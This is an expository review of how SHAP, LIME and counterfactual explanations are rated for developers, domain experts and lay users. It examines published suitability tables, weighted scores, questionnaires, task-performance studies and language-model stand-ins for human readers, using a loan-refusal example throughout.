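If each explanation takes 54 seconds, a loan officer with one customer at the desk could probably wait, but a developer would need more than six days to produce a global summary of 10,000 applicants.

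## How suitability ratings are assigned, and what published ones say

A suitability rating is a single word, such as "high" or "low", for how well an explanation method suits a group of readers. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (Alkhateeb and Solaiman, 2025) rates SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations for developers, domain experts and lay users. The paper proposes a tool that would tell people why a social network recommended a post or advert to them, and it gives the ratings in a review of methods the tool might use.

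| Method | Developers | Domain experts | Lay users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | high | moderate | no rating |
| LIME | high | moderate | low |
| Counterfactual explanations | no rating | high | high |

Alkhateeb and Solaiman do not explain why they gave no rating for two of the nine pairs, SHAP for lay users and counterfactuals for developers. They write that SHAP's complexity limits its use with non-technical readers, so they might have rated it "low" for lay users. The rating for counterfactuals and developers is harder to guess. In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues described several tools that use counterfactual reasoning to find faults in image classifiers and computing platforms, so developers do have some use for counterfactuals despite the missing rating.

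### The definitions behind the ratings

The legend under the table defines "high" as strong suitability "based on clarity, detail, and user control", "moderate" as "partial alignment or interpretability", and "low" as "limited usability due to complexity or abstraction". Only the definition of "high" mentions clarity, detail and user control. A simple, concrete explanation that gives its reader nothing to act on does not clearly fit any of the three ratings.

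The legend also has no rule for combining the criteria when they conflict. "If you had had a stable income, you would have got the loan" is clear and points to an action, but contains very little detail. Alkhateeb and Solaiman list "no internal working details" among the features of counterfactuals and still rate them high for two groups, so detail can't have counted for much. It probably counted for a lot when they rated SHAP for developers, because the features they list for SHAP are consistency, local and global contributions, and complexity, none of which gives a developer any control. The high ratings for SHAP and for counterfactuals seem to be based on different strengths.

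Explanations can reasonably be judged differently for different readers. IEEE P7001, an engineering association's transparency standard, has a separate scale for each of five groups, including end users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, according to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025). Anyone who sees a score knows which group it is for and can look up what that group needs. Alkhateeb and Solaiman use a single set of labels for all readers, so a "high" for developers looks equivalent to a "high" for lay users.

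Their paper describes no raters, no scoring procedure and no test of the three methods, so the ratings appear to be the authors' own reading of the literature. It also includes a survey of 106 professionals from various fields who use social media. Half of them preferred simple explanations of recommendations, and 26% wanted detailed ones. These answers show what people want, but not which of the three methods they would find simple.

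In the same survey, 54% agreed that AI recommendations on social media do not affect their professional decisions. Alkhateeb and Solaiman concluded that they should divide their users by technical background and drop the domain expert category, the only one for which they had rated all three methods.

Their design also seems inconsistent with their ratings, because it uses LIME for everyone. Technical users would see a bar chart of LIME's weights, while other users would see icons and a plain-language sentence based on the same weights. Alkhateeb and Solaiman had noted that LIME is "complex but can be simplified", so their "low" for lay users seems to apply to the raw output. In the loan example, the raw output would be "income 30, savings 20", and a simplified version might be "What your application lacked most was a stable income." An applicant would probably rate the two very differently,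 even though both come from LIME. They had not yet tested either display, but planned a pilot with 30 users of the social network X.

### A mapping from goals to methods

In their 2023 survey, Hashemi and colleagues use more steps to match methods to readers. They start with a user's goal, list the properties an explanation should have for that goal, and then look for methods with those properties. For someone like the refused loan applicant, who wants to change the outcome, they list six properties. The person must be able to act on the advice, which should involve few changes, account for cause and effect, and describe a case that resembles real ones. The method should also run quickly and work with any type of model.

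Hashemi and colleagues' final table covers ten explanation methods and lists all six properties only for counterfactuals. For LIME and SHAP, it lists three: speed, respect for cause and effect, and working with any model. Someone choosing by the properties would therefore pick counterfactuals for the applicant, as Alkhateeb and Solaiman would. The table's column of goals doesn't help with this choice, because it lists changing the outcome as a potential goal of all ten methods.

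That column conflicts with the paper's text, which calls LIME less suitable for changing an outcome because it does not specify which features to change or by how much, and calls SHAP unviable for this purpose. The column of properties can also mislead, because it lists what a user would want from a method, whether or not the method provides it. For example, LIME's list includes respect for cause and effect, though the text states that LIME does not consider it.

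Hashemi and colleagues also call LIME user-friendly, especially for non-experts and for domain experts without a background in AI. They cite an experiment with German loan data in which lay participants found LIME easy to understand and more intuitive than SHAP. This seems to conflict with the "low" rating from Alkhateeb and Solaiman, but LIME could be easier than SHAP and still be harder than a counterfactual. However, Hashemi and colleagues also describe a credit scoring study in which people tried prototypes of all three methods. Counterfactuals gave them the least understanding of the system, and they found SHAP the most useful.

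Some of these conflicts come from confusing a method's "ability" to do a task at all with its "superiority" over the alternatives, a distinction Hashemi and colleagues make. LIME and several kinds of plot can all help with debugging, for example, but which is best depends on the application, the data, the model and the user.

In the loan example, an applicant who knows the score and the pass mark can work out from LIME's narrow-neighbourhood weights that a stable income alone would be enough to pass. LIME can therefore serve the applicant's goal, but the counterfactual serves it better because it gives the answer directly. A one-word rating could mean either that a method can serve the reader's goal or that it does so better than the alternatives. Alkhateeb and Solaiman rate both SHAP and LIME high for developers, which suggests that either will do but doesn't help a developer choose between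 them.

### Five ways to assign a rating

Researchers assign ratings in at least five ways, and a high rating means something different in each.

| Procedure | What a high rating means |
|---|---|
| Authors' judgement | The authors expect the method to suit these readers. |
| Matching of properties | The method's features fit a list of what these readers need. |
| Interviews and questionnaires | Readers like the explanation or feel that they understand it. |
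| Task performance | Readers do something better when they have the explanation. |
| Simulated users | A program does the task better with the explanation, or predicts that people would. |

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed sorting such evidence into three types, which Hashemi and colleagues summarise. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users try the explanations on the real task. For example, loan officers might use them while handling real applications. A human-grounded evaluation also involves people but gives them a simplified task. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as how closely LIME's simple model fits the complex one.

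Questionnaires and task performance can belong to either of the first two levels, depending on who takes part and what they do. Tests with simulated users belong to the third. An author's opinion fits none of the levels because it involves no evaluation, yet many recommendations are based on little else. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2021 review which found that fewer than 21% of papers on counterfactual methods had tested them with users.

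### Judgement turned into scores

Some recent authors split their judgement into several criteria and weight them. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, did this for a system that blocks suspicious card payments at a bank. They gave each method a score from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combined these into one score each for compliance officers, users and developers. The formulas for the last two groups are

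user score = 1.1 × (0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability), up to a maximum of 5

developer score = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × debugging + 0.1 × efficiency

Fidelity is how accurately the explanation reflects the model. The factor of 1.1 gives users extra weight because the system blocks payments without human input. A final score of 3.5 or more counts as high, and one from 2.5 to 3.4 as medium.

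| Method | Comprehensibility | Actionability | User score | Fidelity | Debugging | Efficiency | Developer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3 | 3 | 3.30 (medium) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.70 (high) |
| LIME | 4 | 4 | 4.40 (high) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 (high) |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 5 | 5.00 (high) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 (high) |

This is much easier to check than a bare "high", and checking it shows how much a rating can depend on small differences in the weights. LIME and counterfactuals rate high for developers by the narrowest possible margin. Swapping the weights for fidelity (0.5) and debugging (0.4) would give both methods a score of 3.40 and a medium rating. The weights are too rough to support such a fine distinction. Mestre and colleagues call them first approximations and describe the property scores as heuristic, based on the literature and experts' judgement.

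The overall recommendation is just as sensitive. Mestre and colleagues combine the three groups' scores into one figure, which is 3.82 for SHAP and 3.80 for counterfactuals. They then divide it by a penalty that depends only on the efficiency score, which gives SHAP 15.3 and counterfactuals 11.5. They therefore recommend running SHAP on every payment and keeping counterfactuals for cases that are disputed or under review. If they had given counterfactuals a 4 for efficiency instead of a 3, the two methods would have tied.

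They find it encouraging that the framework led to the same recommendation when they applied it earlier to a model that predicts which employees will leave. But they used the same formulas and multipliers both times and took most of the property scores from the same source, so the agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

Their "users" also include both fraud analysts, who are domain experts, and customer service agents, who pass explanations on to cardholders much as a loan officer does. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separate scores for experts and lay people. Until someone works those out, LIME's 4.40 can't show whether the method deserves the "moderate" that Alkhateeb and Solaiman gave it for domain experts or the "low" they gave it for lay users. The 4 for actionability is also hard to reconcile with Hashemi and colleagues' doubts about using LIME to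 change an outcome.

In 2025, Dhar and colleagues matched methods to people without using scores. They listed developers and validators as the best fit for surrogate methods, among which they include LIME and Kernel SHAP. That pairing leaves out the operators who use a model at work, for whom Alkhateeb and Solaiman rated both methods moderate. Dhar and colleagues present their list as a starting point and warn against reading it as a definitive recommendation.

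Weighted criteria can also include nothing about the reader. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses several measures of explanation quality to merge the output of different methods into one explanation. Of the formulas it compares, a weighted sum and TOPSIS worked best. TOPSIS picks the option closest to an imaginary one with the best value on every measure. Since the measures describe only the explanation, a developer and a loan applicant would get the same result.

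### Interviews and questionnaires

Asking readers directly avoids guessing what they want. Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, interviewed and surveyed professionals in medicine, online grocery retail and energy. For the medical case, doctors rated several ways of explaining a prediction of diabetes risk, including SHAP graphs, sets of rules, tables of coefficients and short texts. They scored each format from 1 to 5 for how interpretable it was and, separately, for how much it would help them decide.

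The doctors liked the SHAP graphs best, followed by the texts and the rules. They liked the coefficient tables and the diagrams of the model's formula least, because they found them hard to understand. They also valued counterfactuals, mainly for helping patients understand their risk and keep to their treatment.

This ranking differs from the table by Alkhateeb and Solaiman, in which counterfactuals suit domain experts better than SHAP does. However, the ranking is based on very few people. Three doctors filled in the questionnaire according to the 2024 paper, but only two according to a 2025 version by Barbu and colleagues. The retail questionnaires had seven respondents and the energy questionnaire had six. The doctors saw counterfactuals only as one of several kinds of text, so they never compared them directly with SHAP graphs, and they did not see LIME at all.

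Barbu and colleagues assumed part of what looks like a finding about user groups. They wrote separate retail questionnaires for decision-makers, who they said prefer detailed technical explanations, and customers, who they said prefer simple ones. In the energy case, they concentrated on managers and wrote that customers "are expected to" want something non-technical.

Ratings from a larger panel can still be inconclusive. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts compared LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that detects signs of poor software design, scoring each method on eight goals. On confidence, for example, LIME averaged 3.70 and SHAP 3.50, a gap that would disappear if two of the experts had each scored LIME one point lower. Half of the experts preferred LIME overall, citing its clarity and ease of use. In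 *ProfileXAI* (2025), by contrast, SHAP was slightly ahead on satisfaction, and the differences between user groups were modest.

Questionnaires record people's impressions of an explanation, which matter if the aim is to get them to read it. But the refused applicant might be satisfied with a SHAP chart and still wrongly believe that savings would be enough to get the loan. Detecting that misunderstanding requires asking a question that has a right answer.

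### Task performance and simulated users

To measure task performance, researchers ask people questions that have right answers and compare the results with and without each explanation. Such studies are expensive, so most cover only a few methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed first screening the methods with a simulated user, a machine-learning program that receives the same information as a participant would. The program is trained on examples with the answers supplied and then tested. If it can't learn to answer from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and people are unlikely to do better.

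Chen and colleagues compared the program with people on three tasks. For the first, forward simulation, they took the human results from an earlier study, in which LIME raised people's accuracy from 70.7% to 81.9%. The program also did better with LIME than without it. For the other two tasks, they recruited online workers, 20 for each type of explanation. One task was to say whether increasing a particular feature would increase the model's output. The other was to detect whether the developer had filled gaps in the training data with an average value, which can distort a model.

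| Task | Information given | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | no explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME did clearly better on the first of these tasks and SHAP on the second. The loan example shows why SHAP is a poor guide to the effect of increasing a feature. With the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP gives savings −12.5 for the applicant who has neither feature and +12.5 for the one who has only savings, even though having savings raises the score in both cases. The sign shows whether the applicant is better or worse off than average on that feature. It doesn't show which way the score would move if the feature increased, which is what LIME's weight estimates.

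The people in both tasks came from the same pool of online workers, so the difference in results comes from the question and not from the reader's background. This is a serious problem for any table with a single rating per group. On these results, LIME would deserve a higher rating than SHAP for lay users who want to know the effect of a change, and a lower one for lay users looking for faults in the data. Few lay users will look for faults in the data, which is a developer's task that Chen and colleagues borrowed from a study of data scientists. Their result on that task fits SHAP's "high" rating for developers, but they did not test it on developers, and neither task included counterfactual explanations.

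The program was far more accurate than people throughout. Chen and colleagues warn against reading its score as a forecast of human accuracy, because the program doesn't have people's biases or lapses of attention. They recommend using only large gaps between methods to decide which ones to test on people.

### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Since 2025, researchers have also tried using language models as simulated readers. These models are supposed to react to an explanation as a person would, whereas Chen and colleagues' program only had to find the information in it.

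Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave versions of five published studies to 14 language models to test whether the models would put the explanations in the same order as people had. They did not expect the scores to match, and compare this to two badly adjusted thermometers, which can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose people score 60% with one explanation and 70% with another. If a model scores 15 points too high on the first and 20 too high on the second, it gets 75% and 90%, and the order stays the same. If the errors are 25 and 10 points, it gets 85% and 80%, and the order is reversed. The method is therefore safest when the explanations differ greatly in their effect on people, but a small human study would also find the difference in that case.

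The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, so swapping two adjacent conditions in the ranking still gives 0.5, and a model that ordered the conditions at random would have an even chance of scoring at least that much. For the study on recourse, Kenny and colleagues instead measured whether the models were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. In people, the link between willingness and the size of the changes was only moderate, so a model with a very strong link would raise the average while behaving less like people.

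One of the five studies directly concerns SHAP and domain experts. In the original 2024 study, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by editing its training data. Some had a dashboard with SHAP-based feature importance and decision rules, some had one that described the data, and some had both. Those with both did best, and those with only the SHAP-based dashboard did worst. Twelve of the 14 language models showed some agreement with this order, but the other two, both Claude models, scored −0.5. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement user studies, not replace them.

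Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, are more sceptical. They examined how often people rely on an AI system's answers in different subject areas and whether open language models reproduce the pattern. The best model was off by 22.5 percentage points on how often people relied on the answers and by 8.3 points on the differences between subject areas. They estimate that repeating the study with a new sample of people would give an error of only about 3.5 points on those differences. They conclude that their audit does not establish such models as valid substitutes for people.

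Language models can also produce the kind of table that opened this section. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), models rated explanations while playing different roles, such as an end user, a data scientist or a machine-learning developer. The end users generally gave the lowest ratings, and the developers and data scientists tended to give higher ones. The role accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity and 60% for clarity, but only 7% for faithfulness. This pattern is plausible and the researchers expected it, but the models were trained on text about end users, including the common assumption that they find technical explanations difficult. The low ratings may therefore repeat the judgement that a person compiling the table would have made anyway.

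## Clarity: whether each group reads the explanation correctly

People who call an explanation clear may mean that it felt easy to understand, that they read it correctly, or that they can now predict what the model will do with other cases. Researchers measure how easy it felt by asking people whether they understood it. They test reading by asking what a number or bar on a chart stands for, and prediction by asking what the model will output for a new case.

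The refused loan applicant could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the bank explains the refusal with SHAP, using an applicant with both features as the baseline, and sends the refused applicant two values, −40 for income and −30 for savings. Two numbers look simple, so the applicant may well call the explanation clear. To read it correctly, the applicant has to know that the numbers divide up the 70 points by which their score falls short of the baseline applicant's. Even someone who knows that cannot work out from the two numbers that savings alone would bring the score to 40. The counterfactual, "If you had had a stable income, you would have got the loan", takes no training to read, but an applicant who reads it correctly still doesn't know how the model would score someone with only savings.

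The published ratings do not separate these meanings. Alkhateeb and Solaiman include clarity in a single label, while Mestre and colleagues give comprehensibility its own score.

### Developers

Alkhateeb and Solaiman rated both SHAP and LIME high for developers. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested how well people with similar backgrounds understand the two. They recruited 46 scientists and practitioners with experience in machine learning or data science, and showed 22 of them SHAP charts and the other 24 LIME charts. Only twelve had used explanation methods before. The model used five features to sort Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, people had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the charts, so the researchers renamed the features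 F1 to F5.

Participants first studied explanations for three homes that the model had classified as low-price. They then answered four questions about each of two new homes in that class, such as which two features mattered most and how the value of F1 affected the chance of a low-price label. Correct answers scored 2 points, wrong answers −1, and "I do not know" 0. The model was confident about one of the new homes, while the other lay close to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another.

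In the prediction test, participants saw one explained home from each price class. Their tasks included predicting how the model would label two more homes, both of which it had misclassified. Participants then repeated the test with extra explanations of homes the model had misclassified and of counterfactual cases close to the boundary.

| Method | Reading score, clear-cut home | Reading score, home near the boundary | Correct predictions at first | Correct predictions with extra cases |
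|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 | 15 of 44 | 23 of 44 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 | 20 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

People who read SHAP explanations did much better than those who read LIME explanations on the clear-cut home, but lost that advantage on the borderline one. Across both homes, the difference between the methods was small enough to be due to chance. The drop matters because borderline cases are often the ones a developer needs to examine. Practice does not explain it, since the borderline home came second and practice should have raised the scores. But there was only one home of each kind, and the two may have differed in other ways that made one harder to read.

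One possible cause is how the software draws its charts. Participants complained that SHAP's scale changed from one chart to the next, so a feature could get a long bar even when every contribution was small. LIME's readers could not see why the range it attaches to each feature differed between homes. For example, one low-price home might have F1 between 0.26 and 0.36, while another had F1 below 0.26.

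In the first round of predictions, readers who saw SHAP explanations were right in 34% of cases, about the same as blind guessing among three price classes, although nine of their 44 answers were "I do not know". Jalali and colleagues noticed that many of these readers had worked out the home's true price class but not the model's mistaken label for it. This is a serious failure for someone debugging a model, who needs to predict its mistakes.

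Both groups' total scores improved with the extra cases. The improvement was clear for LIME, but for SHAP it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Some of the gain may come from having a second try, because everyone saw the same two homes in both rounds and no group repeated the test without the extra explanations. The counterfactual cases were additional homes with their own LIME or SHAP charts, rather than sentences such as "if you had had...". The result therefore supports giving developers borderline examples alongside attributions. It is weaker evidence of how developers would do with counterfactual explanations alone, the combination that Alkhateeb and Solaiman left unrated.

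Participants were poor judges of how well they had read the explanations. Of the 20 the researchers asked, 15 said the first home was harder than the one near the boundary, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the borderline home correctly. Over the whole session, participants' confidence matched their scores with SHAP but not with LIME. More experienced participants scored higher with SHAP, while less experienced ones scored higher with LIME, apparently because they took more time.

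#### What the numbers on the chart stand for

A reader can see which bar is longest without knowing what its length measures. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each person used either the SHAP software package or a tool that displayed a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. The loan formula would be a GAM without its last term.

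The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they set the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so the charts showed a spike in income at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed something odd. One of the 11 ran a separate check on the corrupted data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" On average, the data scientists spotted 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

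In the survey, Kaur and colleagues asked people to describe what the chart axes represented. For the chart explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description. About 23% just repeated the axis title, and 55% did not understand it at all. Many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions, which is like reading the −17.5 for income in the loan example as the applicant's credit score. These percentages combine SHAP and GAM users. SHAP users did worse than GAM users on questions with a right answer, felt less sure of their understanding and found the work more demanding, so the figures for SHAP alone are unlikely to be better.

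Half of those surveyed saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. The people who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, as they should have, but were no more likely than the others to express suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. One respondent who saw a rearranged SHAP chart concluded that a private-sector job and a civilian spouse indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

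#### Whether the charts help at all

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later compared these tools with ordinary data analysis in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar census model, such as which change to a person's data would turn a prediction of low income into one of high income. Some participants had ready-made SHAP or GAM charts. Others had an interactive tool that could also search for counterfactuals and let them edit a person's data. A control group had a normal programming notebook, with links and hints for finding similar information.

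| Tools available | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard with a GAM | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive What-If Tool with SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so blind guessing would average 40%. People with SHAP charts scored barely higher, but they were not guessing. They often chose wrong options that the researchers had included because they would look right to anyone who only glanced at the chart. Access to counterfactuals did not help either, but participants found the interactive tools stressful and cluttered, so the problem may be the screens rather than the counterfactuals.

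People in the control group, who had to search and write code, spent roughly four to six times as long and understood the model better. A developer under time pressure might not put in that effort, with or without SHAP. The control group could also look up explanations, so the experiment does not show that people do best without them.

The two studies found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In 2020, people who felt sure that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). In 2024, people who felt sure of their answers tended to be wrong slightly more often (−0.25). The different questions may explain this. Participants in the 2020 survey answered questions about things they could read off the chart, such as the third most important feature, while those in the 2024 experiment answered questions about the data and the model behind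 it. Someone may judge quite well whether they can read a chart and still overestimate what they have learned from it. Part of the negative correlation may also reflect the control group, whose members were both less confident and more accurate.

Developers notice some of their difficulties. Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, sorted the questions that developers ask about explanation tools on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. About 38% concerned troubleshooting, such as errors when running a tool. Another 20% were about interpreting features and 14% about visualisation. SHAP was by far the most discussed tool, probably because so many people use it, and its charts often caused trouble. LIME was among the tools whose questions were hardest to resolve. But people only post a question when they know they are stuck. The data scientist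 who was satisfied with the spike at age 38 would not have asked anything, so these figures cannot show how often developers misread a chart.

Tests of clarity therefore give little support to the "high" rating for SHAP and LIME. Developers may still get more from the charts than other people would, and someone who knows what to look for can use SHAP to find a fault in the data. In the 2020 survey, respondents read the charts more accurately if they had used machine learning longer and if it made up more of their daily work. A single rating for all developers doesn't show this difference between beginners and experienced users.

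### Domain experts

Alkhateeb and Solaiman rated the clarity of counterfactuals as high for domain experts, and that of SHAP and LIME as moderate. The doctors questioned in 2024 and the software experts questioned in 2026 gave only their impressions of the explanations. The 2024 experiment with healthcare professionals tested performance, and those who had only the SHAP-based dashboard were the worst at improving a model. They may have misread the dashboard, or read it correctly but found that it didn't help them choose which data to change.

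Unlike the developers in these studies, experts know what the features mean and can tell when a pattern is absurd. A doctor would question a model in which a serious illness lowered a patient's risk. But the same knowledge can also lead them to misread an explanation. Jalali and colleagues had to hide the feature names because people answered from their own beliefs about housing. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, one wrong option was that the model had predicted a low income because the person had never married. They included it to catch people who relied on common assumptions about income instead of checking the explanation.

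Suppose a loan officer has long believed that savings protect borrowers from default. SHAP, with the average applicant as the baseline, gives the refused applicant −12.5 for savings. The officer accepts the number because it fits this belief, and doesn't discover that savings never change a decision in this model. The officer would also have accepted −12.5 from a model that worked quite differently. A good test of whether experts read an explanation correctly would therefore include models that contradict their beliefs, and questions about what the model does rather than what is true of borrowers or patients.

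This problem could affect counterfactuals too. "If you had had a stable income, you would have got the loan" describes the bank's scoring formula. A loan officer could easily take it as confirmation that a stable income makes people repay, which is a claim about borrowers that the formula cannot establish. Counterfactuals are rated highly for their plain wording, but that wording might make this mistake more likely because it gives readers no reason to ask whether the sentence is about the formula or about borrowers.

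### Lay users

For lay users, Alkhateeb and Solaiman rated LIME low and counterfactuals high, but did not rate SHAP. Several studies of LIME and SHAP have used people without training in the model's subject area, but most of these participants had technical degrees, which makes them poor stand-ins for the average loan applicant.

Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, showed 60 people from a university environment ten forecasts of how many deals a consultancy would close in a month, based on its recent sales activity. Twenty people saw LIME explanations, twenty saw SHAP explanations, and twenty saw none. After each forecast, the first two groups said whether the explanation had helped them understand the forecast, and the third group said whether they had understood it. Participants answered yes in 86 of 200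 cases with LIME, 82 of 200 with SHAP and 7 of 200 without an explanation.

Saluja and colleagues conclude that the explanations greatly helped lay people to understand the predictions. But even with an explanation, people more often said that they didn't understand than that they did, and nobody checked whether those who said they understood were right. For one month's forecast, LIME's five most important features included two that lowered the prediction, while all of SHAP's top five raised it. Only three features were on both lists. The methods measure slightly different things, so neither list is necessarily wrong, but readers of the two lists would come away with different accounts of the forecast, and both could sincerely report that they understood it.

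Another 2021 study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues), measured both satisfaction and performance. Its 60 participants looked for bleeding in images of the gut taken by a swallowed camera. None was a doctor, 54 had a background in science or technology, and about half had heard of explainable AI. Each judged 16 images without help, then judged the same images with the important areas marked. One group of 20 saw LIME's markings, another saw SHAP's, and the third saw those of Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), a method one of the researchers had worked on for years. Everyone then looked at 12 more explanations, five of which were wrong, and said whether each was correct.

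| Measure | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses without explanations (of 16) | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct diagnoses with explanations (of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly (of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| People who said they understood (of 20) | 16 | 16 | 18 |

People were clearly more satisfied with SHAP than with LIME, but they were no better at telling correct explanations from wrong ones with SHAP than with LIME. They also made slightly fewer correct diagnoses with SHAP than without it, though all the changes in diagnosis could be due to chance. For these readers, SHAP therefore ranks well above LIME only if the ranking is based on satisfaction rather than test results.

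An individual's satisfaction was also an unreliable guide to their accuracy. In the SHAP group, more satisfied people made more correct diagnoses, but in the LIME group they made fewer. Knapič and colleagues suggest that the people who did best with LIME could see how much better its markings might have been. With 20 people in each group, either pattern might disappear in a larger study.

The test also suited some kinds of explanation better than others. LIME and CIU outlined the relevant part of the image, whereas SHAP coloured areas green if they supported a diagnosis and red if they contradicted it, for both possible diagnoses. Readers took 23 minutes on average to finish with SHAP and 16 with LIME. SHAP gave them more to interpret, and the extra information was of little use for deciding whether an image contained blood. These results may not apply to a loan applicant reading two SHAP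 numbers, which is a different task.

Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, found that people without training in machine learning can develop an illusion of understanding when they read explanations. Psychologists call the general effect the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. A bank that asks its customers only whether an explanation was clear would mistake this illusion for understanding.

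#### Counterfactuals and understanding the system

One reason to rate counterfactuals high for lay users is that people often wonder what would have happened if they had done something else. Hashemi and colleagues note that children learn from such examples too. They also cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne's distinction between counterfactuals that add something that did not happen and those that remove something that did. After an accident with a self-driving car, one can imagine that the car had braked earlier, which adds an action, or that it had not swerved, which removes one. The loan counterfactual adds a stable income.

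However, in the credit scoring study that Hashemi and colleagues described in 2023, counterfactuals gave people the least understanding of the system, and people found SHAP the most useful. These results fit badly with a "high" rating for counterfactuals and a missing rating for SHAP.

The conflict is smaller if the rating is about the explanation and the study's question was about the system. A refused applicant can fully understand the counterfactual and still correctly report knowing little about how the bank scores people. An applicant who sees SHAP's numbers learns that the model uses both income and savings, and roughly how much each contributed. The counterfactual omits savings, so the applicant might conclude that the model ignores them. A researcher would have to test for that conclusion directly, for example by asking whether an approved applicant with savings would score higher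 than one without.

The same 2023 survey describes an experiment with German loan data in which lay people considered LIME more intuitive than SHAP. Finding an explanation intuitive doesn't mean reading it correctly, though. A lay reader who finds "income 30, savings 20" natural has no reason to suspect that LIME would have produced different figures with a wider neighbourhood.

### Predicting what the model will do

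Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their prediction tests to rule out several ways of succeeding without understanding the model. An explanation of the case being predicted may reveal the model's output, so they gave no explanations for the test cases. If the model is usually right, people can also succeed by working out the true answer, so Hase and Bansal chose cases where the model was wrong as often as it was right.

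The study used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case with the model's output and predicted whether a particular change to the case would change the output. They answered once without an explanation of the original case and once with it. Any improvement between the two rounds should be due to the explanations or to having a second try.

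The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal required this because the explanations involved probabilities. The students knew more than most loan applicants and less than most developers, so the results cannot simply be applied to either group.

One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted income from census data. SHAP was not among the methods. The method closest to a counterfactual explanation, Decision Boundary, changed the input step by step until the model's output flipped, then showed the reader the last few steps. Prototype showed a similar known case, and Anchor gave a rule under which the output would probably stay the same. A Composite explanation combined all four methods. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations.

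| Method | Census data | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are wide, from about ±8 to ±13 points. Only two results are clearly above zero: LIME's gain on census data and the Prototype method's gain in counterfactual simulation. LIME's gain of 11 points would be useful, but the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The estimate also comes from only a few students, because Hase and Bansal divided 39 test sessions among ten combinations of method and data.

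Decision Boundary produced a gain of only 2.5 points in counterfactual simulation, even though both concern changes to an input. A reader who knows one set of changes that flips the output can't necessarily tell what a different set would do. Similarly, knowing that a stable income would lead to approval doesn't help the loan applicant predict the effect of savings.

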